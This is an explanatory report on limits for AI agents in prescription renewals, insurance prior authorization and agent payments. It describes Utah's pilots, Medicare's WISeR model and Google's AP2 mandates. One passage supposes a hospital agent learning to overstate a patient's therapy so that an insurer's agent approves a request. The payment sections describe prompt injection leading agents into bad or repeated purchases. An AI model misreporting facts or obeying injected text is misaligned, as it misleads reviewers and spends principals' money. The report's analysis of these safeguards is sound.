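Utah has gone further and set out a path by which software could renew prescriptions before any physician sees them. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test AI products. In October 2025, the office signed an agreement with the company Doctronic and the state's licensing division, and published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to another 12.

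A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software matches the name and drug and checks Surescripts, a prescription network, for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

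The agreement lists 192 drugs and supplements, from vitamin D to blood pressure pills, antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine lab monitoring. The last exclusion doesn't cover every drug that calls for a blood test. In the same memo, the office asks for one around the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

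Physicians review less as the trial advances. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a newer Utah pilot with the same three stages, in which software from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla Health: first prescriptions for topical acne drugs |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
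| The software issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews them afterward | Next 1,000 patients, every decision | Next 500 patients, daily reviews |
| The software issues prescriptions alone and a physician reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

Nolla's software makes a larger decision because it starts a treatment, but it moves to the second stage after fewer patients. One possible reason is that it can do less harm, since it can choose only among preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne or oral drugs.

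In the first stage, the physician reviews a renewal before it takes effect. From the second stage on, the patient may already have taken the first pill by the time the physician opens the case, so the pharmacist is the last person who can stop a bad renewal in time. Doctronic must mark its renewals as coming from an AI system, and a pharmacist can refer any of them to one of the company's physicians.

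The software must escalate when Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The agreement also mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but gives no figures.

In May 2026 the office proposed more specific triggers. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, the software would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, signs of a brain hemorrhage, newly started painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. A yes to any question would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current lab results on file and a physician visit at about day 90. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. Another company's renewal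 pilot has similar fixed triggers, which the Utah Department of Commerce calls hard stops. They include suicidality, pregnancy and signs of mania.

### What the first months showed

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the software and a physician disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside security test found that the system might be vulnerable to users who try to trick it. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

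Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months. Of every 100 such recommendations, the first physician agreed with 91 and wanted more information on the other nine. A second physician agreed with the software on about six of those nine, which produces the headline figure of 97% agreement. Physicians considered 31% of the software's escalations overly cautious.

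The 97% figure is generous because a recommendation counts as appropriate if either physician accepted it. Both physicians also judged it on the information the software had gathered, so if the software failed to ask about a new kidney disease, two careful physicians could approve a dangerous renewal. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

Even if we treat the remaining 3% as the true error rate, whether physicians should keep reviewing every case also depends on what errors cost. At $12 per review, as in the earlier example, letting the software act alone is cheaper only if the average error costs less than $400. A needless antacid renewal may well cost less than that, but a serious bleed costs far more, which is a good reason to set separate rules for blood thinners, as the office proposed.

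Seven months after launch, the trial was still in its first stage. Its figures therefore describe software that advises physicians, and 250 patients would be too few to reveal rare but serious errors anyway.

### The objections and the state's defense

In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the trial's immediate suspension and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone has to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients can stay on outdated treatment for years.

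The state refused the next day, arguing in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the trial already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. That argument no longer applies once the second stage begins. The American College of Physicians later focused on this point, warning that agreement between software and physicians does not by itself show that the software is safe to use independently. Earlier, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) had argued that even a small error rate causes real harm at scale.

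The office makes a better defense in its May memo, which compares the trial with current practice. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can already give some emergency refills based only on dispensing records. In many clinics, a covering clinician approves queued requests with little individual review. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and patients who go without their medication can also be harmed. The office cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

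But the office also concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the customer and may know their history, and that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats. It still decided not to require access to the patient's full medical record. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share the record or accept a free telehealth visit, and that Doctronic note the reason if they decline. The comparison makes it plausible that the software's refills are no worse than hurried human ones, but it doesn't show that they can replace careful ones.

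### Who is liable

The agreement suspends licensing enforcement against Doctronic and against physicians whose only role is to lend their names to the software's renewals. Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

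Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. It is unknown whether a court would hold the company responsible in the way it would a prescribing physician. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled this, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Federal rules may still apply, because a state can waive only its own. The law professor Sara Gerke asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA review. Under the FDA's criteria, neither company's software seems to qualify for the exclusion once it prescribes alone, because no professional reviews the recommendation first. Nolla's software also works from photos of the patient's face, which the FDA treats as medical images if software analyzes them for a medical purpose. The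 question may stay theoretical for now. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene in the Doctronic trial.

### Human oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Article 14 requires developers to make these systems open to human oversight. In the United States, by contrast, a developer can avoid device regulation by making software reviewable.

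Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The oversight required depends on the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, for which two people usually have to confirm a match. A system whose renewals physicians only sample could therefore satisfy Article 14 if someone competent watches it and can intervene, but it would fall outside the FDA's exclusion.

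The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2027 as the start date for AI in these products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2, 2028.

### Why the limits rarely use a confidence score

When a limit is based on the type of decision, an outsider can check it. A pharmacist can see that a drug isn't on Utah's list, and a regulator can see whether software displays its sources, but neither can tell whether a stated confidence of 97% is accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the bias in stated confidence differs between models, so a confidence threshold may not stay valid when the developer replaces the model, while a list does.

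Lists still contain judgments about probability. The experts who accepted antacids and rejected opioids had a view of how often each goes wrong and how badly, even if they never put a number on it. Such judgments can be mistaken. Flecainide was on the list when the trial began, and the office proposed removing it only after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns.

A hospital could write a similar rule for scan requests. Its agent might submit routine requests for chronic back pain without a clinician's approval if the record rules out a recent injury, new leg weakness and loss of bladder control. If any of these is present, or the record doesn't mention it, the case would go to a physician immediately, however confident the agent is. The insurer could apply the same rule to its own agent, because it doesn't depend on which model either side uses.

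## Prior authorization: automatic approval and human denial

US rules on insurance review often let software approve a request for care by itself but allow only a qualified person to deny one on medical grounds. These rules depend on the outcome of the decision, whereas the FDA and Utah limit medical software by the type of decision.

### One request from order to appeal

When the physician orders the MRI scan for the patient with back pain, the hospital first has to find out whether the insurer requires authorization. Epic's ordering screen now shows this for insurers that supply their authorization lists. In HFMA's *AI can improve prior authorization in healthcare* (2026), Jeremy Friese estimates that AI can rule out the need for authorization in about 40% of cases. His company, Humata Health, is automating authorization in Massachusetts.

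If the scan does need authorization, the hospital has to show that it meets the insurer's policy. Friese says staff read these policies, which are 20 to 50 pages long, to learn requirements such as how many weeks of physical therapy a patient must try first. They then look for proof in the patient's record and send it to the insurer by fax or through one of dozens of portals. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes AI tools that collect the notes, explain why the treatment is necessary and check the request for gaps.

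If the insurer's software doesn't approve the request at once, a nurse reads it. Suppose this insurer lets the nurse approve the scan but requires a physician to decide any request likely to be refused. If the physician refuses, the ordering doctor can ask for a peer-to-peer review, a conversation with a doctor at the insurer. The next step is an appeal to the insurer and then, for people with private coverage, to an independent reviewer.

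| Step | What software does in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the scan needs authorization | Answers by itself, if the insurer supplies its list |
| Gathering evidence | Finds notes and drafts the justification at some hospitals |
| Submitting the request | Submits in some programs, while many staff still use portals and fax |
| First comparison with the policy | Approves clear matches at some insurers |
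| Nurse review | Organizes the file for the nurse |
| Physician review | Organizes the file, and may recommend an answer |
| Doctor-to-doctor call | Little, since two people talk |
| Appeal | Drafts letters and predicts which appeals will succeed |

Mello and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 37% used AI for prior authorization. Insurers could automate more approvals, because they grant most requests. Axios reports that they denied at least one in eight requests last year in three large parts of the US market.

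### Who may refuse

The main federal rules on AI in coverage decisions apply to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that replace the government's own Medicare insurance, which mostly serves people over 65. Under a 2023 regulation and 2024 guidance, the plans may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). That restriction applies to both approvals and denials, but a health care professional has to review only the denials.

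An older rule covers private managed care plans in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a service. That seems to exclude software, although the rule doesn't mention AI.

Illinois is more explicit. Only a "clinical peer" may refuse care on grounds of medical necessity, and an insurer may not rely solely on an "algorithmic automated process" for that decision. An agent could still assemble the file and recommend a refusal, as long as a clinical peer makes the decision.

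Other state laws regulate the software itself. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base each decision on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. California requires that the tools be assessed and revised periodically to make them as accurate and reliable as possible. In Texas, the insurance commissioner may inspect an automated review system at any time. Inspectors can find bad approvals as well as bad denials, while a rule about who signs denials does not help detect bad approvals.

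Many insurers also made a voluntary pledge in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical issues. Axios reports that insurers say they have since cut reviews before treatment by 11%, which spares patients the wait and the risk of refusal.

Since January 1, 2026, federal rules have also required Medicaid managed care plans to decide standard requests within seven calendar days and urgent ones within 72 hours.

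### Plans and refusals outside the rules

State protections don't cover most Americans who get insurance through work. Their employers usually self-insure, meaning they pay the claims themselves and hire a company to process them. A federal law on employee benefits, ERISA, generally exempts these plans from state insurance law, and KFF expects it to also override state rules on AI in claims review.

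ERISA separately requires a "full and fair" review, but the Department of Labor hasn't explained what that means when software does the reviewing. The department recently accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical need. The administrator agreed to a settlement that set up a fund for the people affected. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, but the case suggests that existing law can be used against automated denials, though only after patients' claims have gone unpaid.

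Most state laws on AI in insurance review also cover only decisions about medical necessity. If the insurer's agent rejects the scan because the plan excludes it or the member number is wrong, a clinician may never see the request. Some rejections could be classified either way. If the physical therapist's note is missing, the insurer could treat the request as incomplete, which is an administrative matter, or as failing to prove that the scan is necessary, which is a medical one. A hospital and an insurer whose agents deal with each other should specify in the contract how to classify such cases, because the classification determines whether a person looks at them.

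The state laws may not last. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protection. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. KFF considers it an open question whether the federal government can displace state consumer protections in this area.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

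The largest public test of automatic approval with human denial is in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly and had rarely required prior authorization. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began this test, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, on January 1, 2026. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. A private company handles the reviews in each state.

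The services include epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) counts 41 types of service. The digital-rights group EFF counts 13, presumably because it groups them more broadly. Our patient would need approval for an injection but not for the scan, although a planning document that EFF obtained through a lawsuit lists MRI scans among possible additions.

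CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows software to approve a request but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. In announcing the pilot, CMS (2025) said that refusals would come from "licensed clinicians, not machines".

According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company first checks that the service is in the program and that the patient and billing details are valid. If either check fails, it dismisses the request without medical review, and the doctor has to start again. Otherwise, software and clinicians compare the evidence with Medicare's existing criteria. Friese, whose company is one of the reviewers, says that AI can approve a request immediately, while a doctor or nurse reviews uncertain cases. An approval lasts 120 days.

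After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask for a peer-to-peer review. A formal appeal is possible only after the doctor performs the procedure and bills Medicare, which will deny the claim. A patient who forgoes the injection because of the refusal therefore cannot appeal.

Doctors can also skip prior authorization and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Those with a good record can avoid both kinds of review. They qualify if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company approves at least 90% of them. Companies may lower the 90% threshold but not raise it, and Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) puts it at 80% in Washington State. The exemption depends on the doctor's record instead of an agent's confidence, so it covers even requests that software might have found doubtful.

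#### How the companies earn money

CMS pays the companies for refusals that stand and nothing for approvals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the calculation starts with Medicare's average spending on the service in that region. CMS subtracts an amount for claims its regular contractors would have refused anyway, then multiplies the rest by a payment rate and a quality adjustment.

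Suppose the average is $1,000, the discount 3% and the payment rate 10%. The company then earns $97 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. EFF found that a low quality score reduces the payment by only 5–10%, so a company that makes many mistakes would still receive $87 to $92. If half of refusals are reversed, a refusal earns $48.50 on average, before subtracting the cost of the review.

CMS argues that other parts of the design discourage wrongful refusals. CMS pays the company only once for each patient and service, the company bears the cost of every resubmission, and CMS takes back the payment if an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract. These measures work best when doctors persist, because if a doctor gives up after the first refusal, the company keeps its fee even if the refusal was wrong, unless an audit finds the error.

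#### The first results

Use of the covered services fell immediately. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that over the first six months, epidural injections in the six states fell 15% relative to the trend in the rest of the country, and the other services fell about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which supports the view that WISeR caused the drop.

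The effect on injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted. The study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Since Medicare's criteria hadn't changed, the decline in care probably reflects a mixture of refusals, delays and doctors who stopped asking for approval.

Two of the companies issued more than 20,000 refusals in the first three months, according to the records EFF obtained, and Virtix refused more requests than it approved. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* attributes most refusals to documentation that doesn't yet meet the criteria. Doctors can add documents and try again, so the count doesn't show how many patients went without treatment.

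Federal officials defend the pilot as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called it "horrendous." *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) reports that the Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, a month after a Republican-led House committee approved a bill to cut off the pilot's funding. The stopgap law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

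### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

The cost formula gives some support for treating the two errors differently. If a scan costs the insurer $600 and a nurse's review costs $12, the agent should approve the scan by itself when it is more than 98% sure that the scan meets the policy. Suppose also that a physician's review costs $60 and that a wrong refusal does $60,000 of harm on average, because a few wrong refusals delay treatment for a tumor. The agent should then refuse by itself only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the scan does not meet the policy. By Lonkar's calculation, an insurer would need about 3,000 independent refusals without an error to show that its agent is that accurate.

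It would also have trouble counting the errors. An insurer can audit a sample of the claims it paid and has a financial reason to do so. Wrong refusals mostly stay hidden, because few people appeal. In one study of Medicare Advantage that Mello and colleagues cite, nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. People probably appeal the refusals they expect to reverse, so the error rate among all refusals should be lower, but nobody can calculate it from the appeals. This is a good argument for a fixed prohibition on automated denial. Friese, who sells the software, also supports one, saying "I just don't trust the computer to say 'no.'"

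The harm from wrong approvals is easier to overlook. CMS cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022, and notes that unnecessary surgery can injure patients. Yet if only denials need human review, a company can comply by approving every request without reviewing any. About a month before WISeR's launch, the Ohio contractor Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was.

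Michael Chernew, a health policy professor at Harvard, said at a University of Michigan conference that "the secret of prior auth might be the ordeal", HFMA reported. The effort of asking deters some low-value care, so approvals that require no effort from the doctor could increase such care. The case for automatic approval is therefore stronger for a scan than for an implanted nerve stimulator, even if the software is equally accurate on both.

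Requiring a person to decide denials protects patients only if that person examines the case, and reviewers can sign denials in seconds. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary may sway the reviewer before they open the file. They want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary or recommendation. They accept that insurers would save less time this way.

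#### A pending request can work as a denial

Suppose the insurer's agent can't approve the scan and passes the request to a nurse on Tuesday. The scanner slot expires at noon on Wednesday, but the nurse doesn't open the case until Thursday. The patient has lost the scan for now, but no rule on denials applies because nobody refused it.

Such waits were common early in the WISeR pilot. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient. According to Hanson, CMS told the New Jersey contractor Genzeon in February that 459 cases still lacked a decision letter, some after 23 days. EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. Virtix says its average wait fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 by the eleventh week.

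The company's turnaround is only part of the patient's wait. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the 72-hour limit applies only to the company, and requests sent through Medicare's regular contractors can take longer. Each request also needs a tracking number for billing, which can take another 24 to 36 hours to create. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive in about two weeks. In a letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), House Democrats asked CMS for the total time from submission until the physician receives the tracking number.

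One remedy would be to treat a late answer as an approval, which would make the insurer bear the consequences of its delays. But hospitals would then have a reason to send many doubtful requests to a slow insurer, since an agent can write them with little effort. A safer version would apply only to urgent care and low-risk services, and would let the insurer audit the approvals later.

#### Writing what the other agent accepts

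Mello and colleagues describe the rapid adoption of AI by hospitals and insurers as an arms race. Friese thinks this description fits billing, where one side's software picks the codes and the other side's contests them. In prior authorization, he argues, both sides gain from complete requests and quick answers. That is plausible for clear cases, but in doubtful ones the hospital still wants approval and the insurer still wants to avoid paying for unnecessary care.

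Suppose the insurer's agent approves scans automatically after six weeks of physical therapy. If the hospital's agent can see which of its drafts the insurer approves, it may learn, without being instructed to mislead, to write "completed six weeks of conservative treatment" for a patient who went to three sessions. Because the insurer's software may approve requests without human review, no one at the insurer reads the sentence, and the physician who signs the request may be the only human check. Researchers have begun to study this kind of exchange in simulations.

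The insurer's past decisions can also distort the hospital's software. A tool that predicts which appeals will succeed is trained on the insurer's past rulings, so if the insurer consistently rejects appeals, the tool may predict that new ones will fail and discourage hospitals from filing them. Mello and colleagues warn that this rewards insurers for continued denial.

How easily an agent can exploit an approval rule depends on what the rule measures. Chernew contrasts a blood test result, which software can check, with a judgment that a patient is in significant pain, which depends on how someone described the pain. Insurers could limit automatic approval to criteria that their agents can verify at the source. For the scan, the insurer's agent would request the dates of the therapy sessions from the physical therapist's system and ignore the hospital's summary. A request that depends on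 a description of pain would go to a nurse.

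## Payment limits: how much an agent may spend unasked

Ordinary software can enforce a spending limit by comparing a few numbers and names, without relying on the agent, whereas an insurer's agent has to interpret a patient's record before it can approve a scan. The hard part of controlling payments is choosing the right combination of limits, because an agent can stay within any single limit and still spend far too much.

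### The parts of a limit

Suppose the company buying servers also lets its purchasing agent order cables, drives and other small parts. It caps each payment at $500 and sets no other limit. The agent can make 100 payments of $499, or $49,900 in total, without asking anyone.

Payments that are each under the cap can add up to more than the cap, even if nobody is trying to evade it. A seller may charge separately for each part of a delivery, or the agent may repeat an order because a confirmation got lost. An agent may also split a large order because small ones go through without a signature, and a seller's agent may suggest this to close the deal. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) warns that an agent misled by malicious text could pay repeatedly before anyone notices.

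A cumulative cap limits the total of an agent's payments. If the cap is $2,000 a month, the agent has to stop after four payments of $499. But if the cap resets on the first of the month, the agent can spend $2,000 on January 31 and another $2,000 the next day. A cap on spending over any 30 consecutive days prevents this.

| Part of the limit | Example | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
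| Cap per payment | $500 | A single large mistake | Many payments just below the cap |
| Cumulative cap | $2,000 in any 30 days | Split and repeated orders | Bad purchases that fit within the total |
| Number of payments | Ten in any 30 days | A fault that repeats a small payment | A few large payments |
| Permitted payees | Six approved suppliers | Payments to strangers | Overpaying an approved supplier |
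| Expiry | The end of the project | Use of a forgotten permission | Anything before that date |
| Second approver | Two people above $10,000 | One person's error or fraud | Orders split to stay below $10,000 |

Changing one part of a payment limit can loosen another. If the company allows $2,000 a month for each of six suppliers, the agent can spend $12,000 a month. Adding a seventh supplier raises that to $14,000, even though nobody changed the limit per supplier. According to its documentation, the payments company Dakota therefore lets a customer add a payee only if there is also a cap on the total amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

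### When a second person should approve

Many companies require two people to approve large payments, so that no one person can invent a supplier and pay it. An agent with broad access can undo this protection. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns of an agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments under one identity. Having another agent approve the payment may not help much, since two agents built on the same model could both accept the same false invoice.

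The cost formula suggests when to require each approval. If 1% of orders are wrong, an approval takes $12 of someone's time, and each approver catches 80% of the errors they see, then one approver is worth the cost when a bad order would lose the company more than $1,500. A second approver can catch only errors the first one missed, so adding one pays off only above $7,500. If people sign because a colleague already has, the second approval catches even less and its threshold should be higher.

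These figures are losses, not order prices. The company should also add up related orders, such as all those placed with one supplier within a week. Otherwise the agent can split a $20,000 order that needs two signatures into three that need only one each.

### The European precedent

Since 2019, the EU has combined limits like these to decide which payments are exempt from strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. An agent can't supply its principal's fingerprint, so the exemptions are a useful precedent for what it might do alone, although the EU designed them for human shoppers.

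The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) exempts online payments of up to €30 from full authentication. The bank must also limit such payments since the last full authentication to either €100 in total or five in a row. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five in a row. Customers can also list trusted payees, or authenticate once for a series of equal payments to the same payee.

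The company buying servers might not need any of these. Businesses can use dedicated corporate payment systems without strong authentication if national authorities are satisfied that the systems are equally secure. That exemption has no limit in euros.

Another exemption lets a bank skip authentication for larger online payments if its fraud rate is low enough:

| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
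|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of unauthorized and fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type, over 90 days. Besides keeping this rate low, the bank must check each payment in real time for warning signs such as malware, a strange location or unusual spending. An agent that shops at 3 a.m. from a data center could set off some of these checks even when it is doing what its principal wants.

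For a card payment at the limit, the average loss to fraud would be 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500. The regulation's limits therefore imply that interrupting the customer costs roughly 5 to 15 cents. This estimate is rough because the fraud rate also covers payments that customers authenticated, and exempt payments may be riskier.

#### Why the limit should follow measured losses

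Under the EU's tiers, a bank that cuts card fraud from 0.06% to 0.01% can double the exempt amount, whereas under a fixed limit it would still have to interrupt its customers just as often. A bank must report to its regulator when its fraud rate exceeds a tier's maximum, and it loses that tier after two consecutive quarters above the maximum, so nobody has to argue about whether the old limit was too generous.

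The bank also has money at stake. Under the EU's payment services directive, if a bank didn't require strong authentication, its customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment unless the customer committed fraud.

A company could set its agent's limit in a similar way, for example by raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 after bad orders have cost less than 0.5% of spending for two quarters. It would need its own measure of loss, because the EU's measure counts only unauthorized and fraudulent payments, not mistakes such as ordering the wrong servers. It would also need enough orders to judge the agent's error rate. One quarter without errors is weak evidence, because an agent that makes 50 orders a quarter and gets 1% of them wrong has about a 60% chance of having such a quarter.

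#### What the new EU rules change

The EU has agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation, and the Council of the EU circulated the final compromise text in April 2026. Clifford Chance expected publication by early summer (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026). The package includes new measures on strong customer authentication, according to Zammit and Savona. PwC Legal expects most of the European Banking Authority's new technical standards 12 to 18 months after the rules enter into force, which would be mid-2027 at the earliest. The 2018 amounts and fraud rates therefore probably still apply in December 2026.

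Payment firms will have to offer customers spending limits, according to A&O Shearman's *European Council and Parliament reach provisional agreement on EU payments package*. These limits are close to what agents need.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A seller can't see a limit that exists only in the buyer's bank or software. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with this by putting the limit in a *mandate*, a signed record of what a principal has allowed an agent to buy. Google developed AP2 and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. Version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the user is absent, came out on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

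#### When the user is present

When a purchasing officer is present while an agent buys servers, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the agent fill a cart and the seller sign a statement of the cart's contents and price. The agent then drafts a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Both mandates contain a code computed from the seller's statement, and the code would no longer match if anyone altered the statement.

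The officer reads the drafts on a "trusted surface", a screen that must be controlled by ordinary code, not a language model. After passing a fingerprint or similar check, the officer approves the drafts, and the trusted surface then signs them.

The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the wallet or bank service that holds the card details. If the provider finds no problems, it releases a payment token for this purchase. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the seller, who compares the mandate with the cart and starts the payment. The seller's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart, and signed receipts go back to the agent.

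#### When the user is absent

If the officer wants to leave, the agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The officer then signs *open* mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order. They might allow twelve servers of either of two models, from any of three sellers, for at most $18,000, until Friday. They also contain the agent's cryptographic key, so other software can't use them.

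When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs *closed* mandates for that order with its own key and presents them with the officer's open ones. The receiving software checks the order against each limit and must refuse it if it doesn't recognize one of the limits. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the seller can also return an error that brings the officer back to approve the final order. The seller can therefore require a human decision even when the buyer's own threshold doesn't.

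| Who checks | What the mandates let them verify | What the mandates leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The goods, quantity and seller match what the officer allowed | Whether the company needs the servers |
| Wallet or bank | The amount, payee and payment date fit the limits | What is in the cart |
| Payment processor | The payment belongs to this cart | Whether the price was good |
| Arbiter in a dispute | What each party saw and signed | Why the agent chose this offer |

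The seller doesn't receive the payment mandate, so it needn't learn that the buyer would pay up to $18,000. But AP2 lets one company fill several roles, so a seller that processes its own payments could see the maximum and ask for a price closer to it next time.

Open mandates may also fit poorly with EU law. The European Commission's regulation requires strong authentication of an online payment to be tied to a specific amount and payee, but the officer may not know either when signing.

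#### Limits inside a mandate

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines most parts of a payment limit, including a range for each payment, a total budget, a number of payments, a list of payees and an expiry time. In its sample, the permission lasts one hour. The mandate has no field for a second approver, so a company that requires two approvals would have to collect both before anyone signs.

The budget works only if someone keeps a running total. AP2 requires whoever checks the budget to add up the earlier payments, but a mandate can permit several payment methods. If two wallets don't share a running total, each could approve payments up to the full budget.

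To prevent an agent from using the same permission twice, the protocol also bars it from submitting another order under an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous order failed. Wallets and payment processors may reject overlapping orders but don't have to. This protection therefore depends partly on the buyer's software, which should not give the language model access to the signing key.

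The documentation has a simpler problem with units. It defines the cap per payment in cents, so that 20000 means $200, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, which looks like a dollar amount. The total budget has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. Two programs that interpret these fields differently could turn a $200 cap into a $20,000 one. Reid and colleagues warned about this kind of mismatch, and the two organizations should test for it before they rely on a mandate.

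### What the record can't settle

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text manipulates an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and aims to limit the damage from a bad purchase. Malicious text could still lead the agent to buy an overpriced server, and the purchase would pass every check if it was within the officer's limits.

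In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the officer signed and what the seller offered, but not how the agent compared the offers or whether the officer understood the limits. AP2 leaves others to decide how to resolve disputes and how long to keep the records.

*Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, objects that AP2 doesn't record the policy behind a payment, who approved the mandate, or the agent's reasoning. It concludes that there is no evidence for resolving disputes. That is overstated for the current version of AP2, because the signed limits are evidence. But the objection is reasonable when the buyer is a company, because a valid signature doesn't show that the company's rules allowed that employee to sign for $18,000.

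A mandate can also stay valid after the decision behind it changes. In Reid and colleagues' example, the manager lowered the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 after the agent had started. A seller that checks a mandate signed for $20,000 would find nothing wrong. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Contract law determines whether the company must honor such an order.

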